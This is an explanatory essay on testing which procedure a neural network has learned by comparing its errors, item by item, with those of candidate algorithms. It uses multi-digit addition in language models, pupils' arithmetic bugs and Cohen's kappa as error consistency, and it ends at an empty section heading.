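# Comparing a Neural Network's Errors with Those of Candidate Algorithms, Item by Item

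## What item-by-item errors show that accuracy does not

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it until its answers are mostly right, and no programmer writes down the steps from question to answer. Investigators therefore need experiments to find out which procedure the network has learned. In one such experiment, they give the same inputs to the network and to another system, usually a person or an algorithm written out in full, and check whether the two go wrong on the same inputs and in the same way. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1960s to study human perception, and vision researchers later applied it to neural networks.

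People usually measure a system by its accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right. But accuracy is a poor guide to the procedure the system uses, as addition illustrates.

The school method for adding 147 and 255 starts from the right: 7 + 5 = 12, so you write 2 and carry 1; 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1; and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which gives 402. A language model, a network that produces text piece by piece, normally writes its answer from left to right, so it must write the 4 before it has written anything for the columns that produce the carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) proposed in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models use a shortcut, called the *lookahead rule* here: add each column from left to right, and inspect only the next column to guess whether a carry will arrive.

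On 147 + 255, the rule first adds the hundreds digits, 1 + 2 = 3, and then checks the tens digits for a carry. A carry is certain if the tens digits add up to 10 or more and impossible if they add up to 8 or less. Here they add up to exactly 9, so the carry depends on the units digits, which the rule does not use at this stage. It picks a carry of 0 or 1 at random and writes 3 or 4. It gets the remaining digits right because it uses the units digits when it computes the tens. The answer is therefore 302 half of the time and 402, which is correct, the other half. On 147 + 293 the rule is always right, since 4 + 9 = 13 guarantees the carry.

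A cruder procedure, the *no-carry rule*, adds each column separately and drops every carry. It turns 147 + 255 into 392, every time.

### Two systems, both at 70%

Suppose one system runs the lookahead rule, another runs the no-carry rule, and both answer the ten sums below. In the first six sums the tens digits add up to 9, so the lookahead rule has to guess six times. The table shows one possible run, in which three of these guesses are wrong.

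| Sum | Correct answer | Lookahead rule (one run) | No-carry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 402 | **302** | **392** |
| 256 + 142 | 398 | **498** | 398 |
| 324 + 271 | 595 | **695** | 595 |
| 413 + 284 | 697 | 697 | 697 |
| 532 + 164 | 696 | 696 | 696 |
| 605 + 292 | 897 | 897 | 897 |
| 236 + 125 | 361 | 361 | **351** |
| 252 + 163 | 415 | 415 | **315** |
| 231 + 124 | 355 | 355 | 355 |
| 412 + 365 | 777 | 777 | 777 |

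*Wrong answers are in bold.*

The lookahead rule and the no-carry rule both score 70%, but their errors show that they work differently. The lookahead rule adds a carry where none belongs (498 instead of 398), an error the no-carry rule can never make. The no-carry rule fails on 236 + 125, which the lookahead rule cannot get wrong. Both rules fail on only one sum, and they give different wrong answers to it.

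An *item* is one input that every system in the comparison receives, such as a sum here or an image in a vision experiment. A system's *correct/incorrect record* lists its successes and failures in the order of the items. The lookahead run's record is 0001111111 and the no-carry rule's is 0111110011, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. A system's *answer record* lists the answers themselves. It holds more information, because the correct/incorrect record shows the wrong answers 302 and 392 both as 0.

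A *candidate algorithm* is a procedure that the investigator suspects the network uses, specified fully enough that anyone could work out its answer to every item. "It adds each column separately and drops every carry" qualifies, but "it is bad at carrying" is too vague. A system's *error profile* lists the items it gets wrong and the wrong answer it gives to each. If chance affects the answers, the profile lists the probability of each wrong answer. For example, the lookahead rule has a one-half chance of answering 302 to 147 + 255.

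*Matched accuracy* means that two systems get the same share of items right, as these two do. This condition is useful because unequal accuracy alone produces disagreement. If one system gets 90% of the items right and another gets 60%, they must differ on at least 30% of the items, whatever procedures they run. Matching accuracy removes that source of disagreement, but the systems may still miss different items. If each misses three items in ten, they may miss the same three and agree about all ten, or miss six different items between them and agree about only four.

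### Green's single trials

The idea that a theory should predict individual responses comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli such as tones and flashes give rise to judgements. In 1964 the psychologist David Green distinguished "molar" theories of perception, which predict averages, from "molecular" theories, which predict single trials. A molar theory might predict that a listener will detect a faint tone on 75% of trials, while a molecular theory would predict that the listener will miss the tone in a particular burst of noise. Green thought psychophysics should aim to predict single trials. He also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models were good enough.

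By 2020, accuracy could no longer distinguish people from convolutional networks, a type of neural network built for images, on ordinary photographs. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the two, and both scored around 96%. Being able to inspect every number inside a network was not much help either. Geirhos and his colleagues likened this to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists know almost completely but whose behaviour they still cannot fully explain. They therefore returned to Green's proposal and checked whether people and networks fail on the same individual images.

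By this standard, many measures that look detailed are still molar. A confusion matrix, for example, records how often a system gives each response to each category of image. If two networks each mistake 10 cats in 100 for dogs, their matrices have the same entry in that cell, even if they misclassify entirely different cats. Geirhos and colleagues also criticized earlier work that did compare responses image by image. That work had pooled many people's answers before making the comparison, and in one case the score rose automatically whenever the two systems were more accurate.

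The addition research shows how an average can hide a difference between a model and a candidate algorithm. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the lookahead rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of two-number sums. They then tested two small language models from 2023 and 2024. Gemma-7B scored 97.12%, or 98.04% when the prompt included a solved example, and Mistral-7B scored 94.60% and 97.46%. Most of these scores are close to 97.4%, but the calculation wrongly treats all nineteen possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with evenly spread digits the rule has to guess on 10% of sums and gets half of those wrong, which makes its accuracy 95%. Gemma scored higher than that, so it must have done better than chance on the sums where the rule can only guess.

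Their other test comes closer to what Green had in mind. They built five sets of a hundred sums, each with a different pattern of carries, and measured accuracy on the first digit separately for each set. Both models did well when the tens digits alone determined the first digit, and both were error-prone in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9. This is much better evidence for something like the lookahead rule, because the errors fell where the rule should produce them. But each result is still an average over a hundred sums, so it doesn't show whether the wrong answers were the ones the rule would give. Baeumel and colleagues found the same pattern in a third small model, Llama-3-8B, using six-digit numbers. They did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

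### What different errors and shared errors imply

Errors are better evidence that two systems run different procedures than that they run the same one. Two systems that run the same procedure give the same answer to every item if the procedure involves no chance, so if their errors differ, their procedures differ. One sum can be enough to show this. For example, a system that answers 361 to 236 + 125 is not running the no-carry rule.

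Shared errors do not show that two systems use the same algorithm. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish a *decision rule*, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, from a *strategy*, which is the algorithm that produces those outputs. Several algorithms can implement the same decision rule. Their example is sorting. Quicksort picks an element of a list, puts the smaller elements on one side of it and the larger on the other, and repeats this within each part. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both produce the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart.

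An addition procedure could work from left to right and look ahead as far as necessary, all the way to the units if the columns in between each add up to 9. It would answer every sum exactly as the school method does, so telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as the network's internal activity. Baeumel and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the digits of the answer from the models' internal states when the models were about to write the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the classifiers identified the units digit less than 24% of the time, which suggests that these models were not looking that far ahead.

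Errors can also coincide for reasons that have little to do with procedure. Some items are hard for nearly everyone. Most systems, however they work, will misclassify a blurred photograph of a cat in the dark. Presentation order can also matter, because people tire. If two volunteers see the same images in the same sequence, both may make more errors near the end. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the order separately for each participant.

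Geirhos and colleagues write that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared procedure. This is right for procedures without a random element. But two systems that share a procedure with a random element may make errors on different items.

If a network really does run the lookahead rule, both it and a perfect copy of that rule will guess independently on the first six sums in the table. On average, each will miss three, and they will have only 1.5 misses in common. The lookahead and no-carry systems in the table have one in common, so on ten items a correct candidate and a wrong one can look much the same. The problem gets worse if the investigator drops the last four sums as too easy, because on the remaining six the two copies will agree only about half of the time, as two unrelated coin tosses would. *Beyond accuracy* claims that zero error consistency (its score for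 agreement on right and wrong beyond chance) implies that two systems do not use the same strategy, but this is too strong for a strategy that includes random guessing.

When volunteers do the same hundred trials twice, in tasks such as picking which of two noisy stimuli contains a signal, they typically give the same response on only about three trials in four. Random guessing between the two options would give the same response on half the trials. So even a model that copied a volunteer's procedure perfectly would mispredict many of the volunteer's answers.

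*A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) compares a neural network with people on pairs of shapes shown at different angles. The network was right 96.18% of the time. Its error consistency was 0.01 with one group of people and 0.08 with another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also gave up on predicting how many actions people would take on a given pair, and how long they would need, because individuals differed too much from one another. When people vary that much, a score near zero might mean that the network uses a different procedure, but it might also reflect noise or the small number of errors the network makes, fewer than four in a hundred.

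### The order of work

Because of these difficulties, an investigator has to write down each candidate's answer to every item, with probabilities where it guesses, before looking at the network's answers. This order removes the temptation to adjust a candidate until it fits. The investigator then scores each candidate's agreement with the network. The simplest score uses only the correct/incorrect records and subtracts the agreement expected by chance, as in Cohen's kappa. A stricter score uses the answers themselves, so that two different wrong answers, such as 302 and 392, no longer count as the same mistake.

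To interpret either score, the investigator needs a baseline, the score that a wrong candidate would reach merely because some items are hard for everyone, and a ceiling, the score that the right candidate would reach given the guessing on both sides. The choice of items also matters. The last two sums in the table cannot tell the two rules apart, since both rules always get them right, but 236 + 125 does so immediately. Ten items are too few when one of the candidates makes random choices, so the investigator has to work out how many are enough.

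It makes sense to choose between the candidates only after that, and the choice has to include the option of rejecting them all. A network that kept answering 412 to 147 + 255 would not be running the lookahead rule, the no-carry rule or ordinary addition.

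## Writing down what each candidate predicts

An investigator finds out what a candidate algorithm predicts by writing it as a program and running it on the same items the network received. The program stores one answer per item unless the candidate involves chance. In that case, it stores every possible answer and its probability, because a single run would record only one set of guesses.

Descriptions in words are too vague to settle what a candidate predicts. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, asked trainee teachers to describe faulty arithmetic procedures. One wrote "Does not like zero in the bottom" about a procedure that gives zero whenever it subtracts zero from a number. Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MALRULELIB*, described a pupil's misconception to three large language models and asked them to predict the pupil's answer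 to a new problem. The models were right only 47.5% of the time. A program avoids this problem, since everyone who runs it gets the same predictions.

### The lookahead rule as a program

The two units digits sum to t₀, the tens digits to t₁ and the hundreds digits to t₂. In ordinary addition, the carry out of column i is cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down and c₀ = 0 because nothing carries into the units. The answer's digit in column i is the last digit of tᵢ + cᵢ. Each carry depends on the one before it, so the hundreds digit can depend on all three columns.

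The lookahead rule of Baeumel and colleagues breaks this chain. To find the carry into a column, it takes the digit sum t of the next column to the right and computes the carry with both the smallest and the largest carry that could arrive there. When adding two numbers, these are 0 and 1, so the results are ⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋. If the results agree, the rule uses that carry. If they disagree, which happens only when t = 9, it picks one at random with equal probability.

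For 147 + 293, the column sums are t₂ = 3, t₁ = 13 and t₀ = 10. The carry into the hundreds is 1 whether it is computed as ⌊13 / 10⌋ or ⌊14 / 10⌋, so the first digit is 3 + 1 = 4. The carry into the tens is ⌊10 / 10⌋ = 1, so the tens column totals 13 + 1 = 14 and the second digit is 4. The units digit is 0, which gives the correct answer, 440.

For 147 + 255, the column sums are 3, 9 and 12. The carry into the hundreds is ⌊9 / 10⌋ = 0 or ⌊10 / 10⌋ = 1, so the first digit is 3 or 4. The other two digits are 0 and 2 either way, and the program stores 302 and 402, each with probability one half.

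Coding the rule also exposes cases that its inventors may not have considered. In 413 + 236, the units digits add up to 9. Taken literally, the formula makes the rule carry into the tens at random and answer 649 or 659, even though nothing can carry into the units. This affects many predictions, because the units digits add up to 9 in one sum in ten. The natural fix is to set the largest carry into the units column to 0, and the predictions below assume this. A similar problem arises when the hundreds digits add up to 9, as in 413 + 524, where the formula gives an even chance of putting a 1 in front and turning 937 into 1937. The investigator has to correct this too or leave such sums out.

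The formula also applies to longer sums. With four numbers, the largest carry is 3, and the rule does not determine the carry for nine of the 37 possible column sums. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, so the carry is either ⌊28 / 10⌋ = 2 or ⌊31 / 10⌋ = 3, and the rule gives either 801 or the correct answer, 901.

### Five sums and their predicted answers

The table has one example of each of the five carry patterns that Baeumel and colleagues tested. It also includes two variants of the lookahead rule that don't guess when the carry is uncertain. One always assumes a carry in that case, and the other never does.

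| Sum | Full addition | Lookahead, guesses | Lookahead, always carries | Lookahead, never carries | No-carry rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 355 | 355 | 355 | 355 | 355 |
| 236 + 125 | 361 | 361 | 361 | 361 | **351** |
| 246 + 155 | 401 | 401 or **301** | 401 | **301** | **391** |
| 252 + 163 | 415 | 415 | 415 | 415 | **315** |
| 256 + 142 | 398 | 398 or **498** | **498** | 398 | 398 |

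*Wrong answers are in bold. Where there are two answers, each has probability one half.*

Overall accuracy would hardly separate the three versions of the lookahead rule. If all digits are equally likely, the units digits produce a carry 45% of the time. When the tens digits add up to 9, the version that always carries is therefore right 45% of the time, the one that guesses 50%, and the one that never carries 55%. Only a tenth of sums have such tens digits, so the three versions get the first digit right in 94.5%, 95% and 95.5% of all sums. Individual answers distinguish them far better. For example, the version that never carries cannot give 498 for 256 + 142, and the version that always carries cannot give 301 for 246 + 155.

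*The Lookahead Limitation* contains two versions of the rule. In its opening example, the model predicts no carry in 147 + 255 and so outputs 3, as the variant that never carries would. The formulas later in the paper choose at random whether to carry. A program based on the opening example would therefore make different predictions from one based on the formulas.

It is also unclear what "at random" means for a language model. Baeumel and colleagues set their models to give nearly the same output every time. Such a model would probably answer 246 + 155 the same way on every attempt, whereas the rule as written would sometimes give 301 and sometimes 401. The rule is more plausible if "at random" stands for some unknown feature of the sum that determines which answer the model gives. The rule then still assigns each answer a probability of one half, but asking the same question ten times no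 longer provides ten independent tests.

### Adding slips to a procedure

The full addition column has no wrong answers, so full addition has an empty error profile. A single mistake by the network would contradict this prediction, but it shouldn't rule out full addition, because a system can follow the right procedure and sometimes fail to carry it out. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) distinguishes such *slips*, in which people do something they did not intend, from *bugs*, which are faulty procedures that people follow consistently. To predict errors from full addition, the investigator has to add a model of how often slips happen, on which items, and what wrong answers they produce.

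The simplest model has a constant *slip rate*, the probability that a system departs at random from its procedure. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) describes a model of this kind for pupils with algebra misconceptions. The pupil gives the faulty rule's answer with probability 1 − η, and the remaining probability η is spread evenly over the other plausible answers. The paper treats a pupil who knows the correct rule but slips as a separate case that needs its own model.

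Full addition with a constant slip rate of 5% would fail on 231 + 124 as often as on 246 + 155. If the slips also spread evenly over all the wrong answers, this candidate makes no useful prediction about which one will appear. An even spread is itself a substantial assumption, and it would have been badly wrong for Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. If a wrong digit were equally likely to be any of the nine alternatives, it would have the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit 44.4% of the time. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the parity was still right 92.7% of the time.

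In another model, the slip rate grows with the number of carries. Suppose full addition drops each carry with probability p, independently of the others. A sum with n carries is then right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, a sum without carries is always right, a sum with one carry is right 95% of the time, and a sum with two is right about 90% of the time. If p is 100%, the model is the same as the no-carry rule. The model also predicts which wrong answers can occur. For 236 + 125, the only possible wrong answer is 351. For 246 + 155, dropping the carry from the units gives 391, because the tens then add up to 9 and produce no carry. Dropping only the carry from the tens gives 301.

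Some carries may be more error-prone than others. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long to add. Many errors occurred at what they call *close carries*, columns that total exactly 9 or 10 including any carry from the right. The models carried when the total was 9 or failed to carry when it was 10. These errors were largely consistent with each close carry failing independently with the same probability. The formula is again (1 − p)ⁿ, but n is now the number of close carries only.

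The next table compares the three models, all of which use full addition and a rate of 5%.

| Sum | Constant slip rate | Each carry may fail | Each close carry may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5%, any wrong answer | never wrong | never wrong |
| 236 + 125 | 5%, any wrong answer | 5%: 351 | never wrong |
| 246 + 155 | 5%, any wrong answer | 5%: 391; 4.75%: 301 | 5%: 301 |
| 252 + 163 | 5%, any wrong answer | 5%: 315 | never wrong |
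| 256 + 142 | 5%, any wrong answer | never wrong | 5%: 498 |

The close-carry model makes the same mistakes on the same sums as the guessing lookahead rule, but at a rate of 5% instead of 50%. The two differ more sharply on 252 + 153, where the tens digits add up to 10 without a carry from the units. The lookahead rule always carries here and answers 405, while the close-carry model sometimes answers 305.

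A noisier version of full addition comes even closer to the lookahead rule. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Wen and colleagues in which a network adds up the contributions of all the columns to the right, random noise shifts the total, and the network rounds the result down to get the carry. For the hundreds digit, the total before noise is a tenth of the tens sum plus a hundredth of the units sum, which is 1.01 for 246 + 155, 0.98 for 256 + 142 and 1.15 for 252 + 163. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the first digit will be wrong about 42%, 34% and 0.1% of the time. The lookahead rule predicts 50%, 50% and 0%. So a procedure that uses every column can produce nearly the same errors as one that ignores the units.

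A model of slips that works for one task may fail on another. Wen and colleagues found that the noise model fitted errors in ten-digit addition. When Bolton and colleagues applied it to products of two-digit numbers, it fitted worse than a flat line, although accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. Slips may also be unrelated to carrying. Bie and colleagues found that models often misaligned the two numbers, as if adding 2360 instead of 236. GPT-5, which mostly made this error, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three.

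Faulty candidates need a slip rate too. With a slip rate of 2%, a single answer of 361 to 236 + 125 is still strong evidence against the no-carry rule, but it no longer rules it out. Ruling it out takes a few more such answers. Fitting the candidate includes estimating its slip rate from data.

### Where candidates come from

Many candidate algorithms for arithmetic come from research on schoolchildren. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, began to write pupils' faulty procedures as computer programs. Their system, BUGGY, is best known from their 1978 article, but the 1977 report by Brown and colleagues already describes how it works. They split addition and subtraction into small steps, such as adding a column or borrowing from the next one, and wrote on average two or three faulty versions of each correct step. The computer could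 swap in a faulty version, work through a pupil's homework and check whether it got the same wrong answers as the pupil.

One pupil wrote down the carry and forgot the units digit whenever a column came to 10 or more. His teacher had thought for much of the school year that his mistakes were random. He answered 3191 to 2975 + 1828, which is what this procedure gives. On 147 + 255 it would give 391, whereas the no-carry rule gives 392.

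The no-carry rule belongs to the same tradition, since Brown and colleagues mention failure to carry as an example of a bug. They also listed the answers that 26 faulty procedures give to 15300 − 9522, whose correct answer is 5778. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 14222, and one who writes 0 wherever borrowing is needed gets 10000. The 26 procedures produce 25 different wrong answers, so one well-chosen problem can separate many candidates.

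By 1980 the group had analysed the work of thousands of pupils. Brown and VanLehn credited a pupil with a bug only if it reproduced the pupil's answers to an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong answers. They also tried to explain why some bugs occur and others don't. In their theory, a pupil who is missing part of a procedure gets stuck, for instance when trying to borrow from a zero, and improvises a way to continue. They could delete parts of the correct procedure and apply a fixed set of improvisations to generate candidate bugs without looking at any particular pupil's errors.

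Such catalogues are never complete. Brown and VanLehn called the BUGGY catalogue an ad hoc theory because they had described the bugs in the most open-ended language they could find. In *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, Orey and Burton (1992) reported that programs of this type failed to diagnose about half the children they analysed.

MalruleLib, which Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, extends the approach to much of school mathematics. It contains 101 faulty rules from 67 publications on how pupils learn, along with 498 problem templates that can generate more than a million different questions. Each rule comes with a program for the correct method, a program for the faulty one, a problem generator and tests of the code. One faulty rule borrows without reducing the next digit, so it gives 124 for 408 − 384 instead of 24. The generator chooses digits that require a borrow in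 the right place, because otherwise the faulty rule would give the correct answer.

Children's mistakes are only a starting point for work on networks. The lookahead rule, for example, came from thinking about how language models write their answers, and a library of pupils' errors probably wouldn't contain it. Investigators can also get ideas from a network's own mistakes, as long as they test those ideas on other items.

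### Testing a candidate on fresh items

BUGGY was also a game for trainee teachers, who set problems to work out a simulated pupil's bug. In one session the pupil answered 199 to 19 + 9. The trainee tried more problems with a single digit at the bottom and concluded that the pupil wrote the bottom number after the top one. The trainee then had to predict the pupil's answer to 8 + 12 and said 812. The pupil's answer was 128, because the bug was to write the single-digit number after the other number, whichever was on top. Both explanations fitted the pupil's answers to all the problems the trainee had set. Brown and colleagues also noticed that some people were so sure of an explanation that they dismissed contrary answers as random noise.

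An investigator who adjusts a candidate to fit a network's answers can make the same mistake. Suppose a network guesses at random on ten sums whose tens digits add up to 9. If the investigator picks whichever variant, "always carries" or "never carries", fits those answers better, it will match 6.2 of the ten on average. On ten new sums, it would match only five on average. If the investigator chooses a variant separately for each sum, the candidate will match all ten answers but predict nothing about new sums.

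The usual protection is to divide the items into two sets before starting. The investigator uses the first set to think up candidates, settle unclear cases such as units that add up to 9, and estimate slip rates. The code then stays fixed, and only the second set counts as a test. If a candidate fails on the second set, the investigator can revise it, but the revised version must be tested on new items.

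## Measuring whether two systems fail on the same items

Once the candidate's program is fixed and the network has answered the test items, the investigator has a record of which items each one got right. Error consistency measures the agreement between these records as a single number. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it from Cohen's *kappa* (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960 to measure how well two raters agree when they sort the same cases into categories. Kappa corrects for the agreement the raters would reach by chance. In error consistency, the raters are the network and the candidate, and the two categories are right and wrong.

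### From four counts to one score

Suppose a network and a candidate algorithm answer the same 1,000 sums, and each gets 100 wrong, including 60 that both get wrong. Kappa can be calculated from just a two-by-two table that counts the sums by whether each system was right or wrong.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| **Network wrong** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
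| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The two systems agree on a sum if both get it right or both get it wrong, so their observed agreement is (860 + 60) / 1,000 = 0.92. That sounds high, but accurate systems agree on most items even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. If the network is right with probability p₁ and the candidate with probability p₂, and their errors are independent, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This gives

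chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which here is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Kappa is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess there could be if agreement were complete:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the example, κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. A score of 1 means the two records are identical, 0 means the systems agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means they agree less often.

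It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of errors. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two error rates and s the share of items that both systems get wrong. Observed agreement is then 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2s, and chance agreement is 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂, so

κ = 2(s − e₁e₂) / (e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂).

The numerator compares the shared errors with the number expected by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) points out that it is twice the covariance of the two records. When the error rates are equal, the formula becomes (s − e²) / (e − e²). Two systems with 100 errors each would share 10 by chance and can share at most 100. These two share 60, which is 50 more than chance out of a possible 90, and 50 / 90 is again 0.56.

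In the first table of ten sums, the lookahead run and the no-carry rule miss three sums each. They share one miss, and the number expected by chance is 0.9, so their kappa is (1 − 0.9) / (3 − 0.9), or about 0.05. Kappa counts the shared miss as agreement even though the two wrong answers differ. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) also notes this limitation.

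The chance level in kappa assumes that a given system is equally likely to fail on every item. In practice some items are harder than others, so a positive kappa needs to be compared with a baseline. Kappa also has sampling error, which is large when there are few items or few errors.

### How accuracy limits kappa

Geirhos and colleagues simulated pairs of systems with independent errors and a wide range of accuracies, and found no correlation between kappa and chance agreement. For such pairs, kappa is near zero on average, as intended, however accurate the systems are. When the systems' errors are related, accuracy still affects kappa, which the researchers say "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it".

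A second candidate gets 200 of the 1,000 sums wrong, including all 100 that the network gets wrong. Both are right on 800 sums and both are wrong on 100, so they agree on 90%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and κ = 0.16 / 0.26 = 0.62. This is barely higher than the first candidate's 0.56, even though the second candidate reproduces all of the network's errors and the first reproduces only 60 of them, because the second also gets 100 sums wrong that the network gets right.

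No candidate with 200 errors could do better against this network. Two systems can share at most as many errors as the more accurate one makes, so their agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. It cannot fall below |p₁ + p₂ − 1| either, because systems that are both right most of the time must sometimes be right together. Sahu and Demirtas (2024), in *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data*, give the resulting limits of kappa. With q₁ and q₂ for the error rates 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, they are

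highest κ = 2 × min(p₁q₂, p₂q₁) / (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

lowest κ = −2 × min(p₁p₂, q₁q₂) / (p₁q₂ + p₂q₁).

The upper limit is easier to remember in terms of odds. A system that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and one that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. If R is the larger odds divided by the smaller, the highest possible kappa is 2 / (1 + R). For these two systems, R = 9 / 4 = 2.25, which gives 0.62 again.

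| Accuracies | Lowest κ | Highest κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −1 | 1 |
| 70% and 70% | −0.43 | 1 |
| 90% and 90% | −0.11 | 1 |
| 99% and 99% | −0.01 | 1 |
| 90% and 80% | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| 90% and 50% | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 99% and 90% | −0.02 | 0.17 |

The gap in percentage points is a poor guide to how high kappa can go. In the last row, accuracies of 99% and 90% differ by only nine points, but one system makes ten times as many errors as the other, and kappa cannot exceed 0.17.

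Kappa's lower limit also depends on the two systems' accuracies. Sahu and Demirtas prove that kappa can reach −1 only if both systems are right on exactly half the items. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa can take any value from −1 to 1 if the two accuracies are equal, but this is true only when both are 50%. Two systems that are each 90% accurate and have no errors in common score −0.11, which a reader could easily mistake for "about chance".

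Geirhos and colleagues also give looser limits that depend only on chance agreement. When chance agreement is 0.74, these limits allow a kappa as high as 1, because two systems that are both right about 85% of the time would also have that chance agreement. An investigator who knows the two accuracies should use the limits based on them.

Verbal labels for kappa don't account for the limits that the two systems' accuracies place on it. A widely used guideline from 1977 calls values up to 0.20 "slight" agreement and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". If a network is 90% accurate and a candidate is 50% accurate, kappa can't exceed 0.20, so their agreement would be called "slight" even if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

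The no-carry rule shows how far a difference in accuracy can lower the maximum kappa. On random three-digit sums whose hundreds digits never add up to more than 8, the rule is right only if neither the units nor the tens produce a carry, which happens in 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of the sums. If a network is right on 95% of them, its kappa with the rule cannot exceed about 0.04. Kappa reaches that maximum when every one of the network's errors falls on a sum that the rule also gets wrong. Even then, the network is right on most of the sums that the rule gets wrong, so the rule is still a poor account of what the network does.

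The same thing happened with pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on line drawings, it recognized 14% of them, while ten people averaged 87%. That gap in accuracy alone limits the average kappa between ResNet-50 and the people to at most about 0.05, yet Geirhos and colleagues read the near-zero scores of networks on line drawings as a sign of a different strategy.

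The limit also applies to networks that are more accurate than people. Athreya and Malladi showed black silhouettes of objects to 45 vision models and compared the results with those of ten people, who were right 71.9% of the time and had an average kappa of 0.489 with one another. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, 30 fell short of 0.489. At these accuracies, kappa is limited by accuracy, although Athreya and Malladi argue that it can vary independently. A model that recognized more than about 89% of the silhouettes could not reach 0.489 whatever errors it made, and one at 95% could not exceed 0.24. Some of the shortfall may therefore be due to the models' higher accuracy.

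### Testing an algorithm that never errs

Kappa cannot test the most obvious candidate for addition, the school method, because that method makes no mistakes. If the candidate never errs, e₂ and s are both 0, so the numerator 2(s − e₁e₂) is 0. The denominator is e₁, which is above 0 as long as the network makes any errors, so κ = 0. The original formula gives the same result. The two systems agree exactly when the network is right, so observed agreement is p₁, and chance agreement is p₁ × 1 + (1 − p₁) × 0, which is also p₁.

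If the network also never errs, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Klein and colleagues prove the result for one perfect system and add that it also holds for a system that is always wrong.

Full addition makes no errors, so it scores 0 against any network that makes some, whether the network got 999 of 1,000 sums right or only 10. A score of 0 is therefore no evidence against full addition. A network that makes no errors on the chosen sums scores 0 against every flawed candidate, and its kappa with full addition is undefined. For these reasons, Geirhos and colleagues require items on which neither system is perfect or merely guessing. A network that has mastered three-digit sums would need to be tested on longer numbers.

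Kappa is also unstable when both systems are almost perfect. When a network and a candidate algorithm each get one sum wrong out of the same 1,000, kappa is 1 if they miss the same sum and −0.001 if they miss different ones.

Adding slips to full addition makes the candidate err, but it then has only a probability of being right on each item, so comparing it with the network requires a version of kappa that accepts probabilities. Athreya and Malladi use one to compare a model with a panel of people, and it works equally well for a candidate that involves chance. On each item, agreement is the candidate's probability of being right if the network was right, and its probability of being wrong if the network was wrong. The average of these numbers replaces observed agreement. Chance agreement uses the candidate's average accuracy, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

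With a constant slip rate of 5%, full addition has a 95% chance of being right on each sum. Its agreement with the network is 0.95p₁ + 0.05(1 − p₁), which equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero again. Full addition would score zero even if the network really ran it and slipped at random on 5% of sums, because this candidate doesn't predict which sums the network will miss. Only a model that gives some sums a higher chance of error than others, such as one that drops carries, can score above zero.

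The same formula can remove the effect of luck for candidates that guess, if it uses their average agreement over all possible runs. In the table of ten sums, a single run of the lookahead rule scored 0.05 against the no-carry rule. Over all possible runs, the lookahead rule is right half of the time on each of the first six sums and always right on the last four. The no-carry rule gets the first, seventh and eighth sums wrong. The two rules therefore agree on an average of three of the first six sums, neither the seventh nor the eighth, and both of the last two, for a total of five out of ten. Chance agreement is 0.58, so κ = (0.50 − 0.58) / 0.42 = −0.19, and the small positive score in the single run was due to luck.

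An investigator could instead simulate many runs, compute kappa for each and take the average. The two methods give slightly different results because runs with different accuracies have different chance agreement. Athreya and Malladi scored the 45 models both against the panel as a whole and by averaging over its ten members, and the two results differed by at most 0.013 for any model.

### Kappa as a share of copied results

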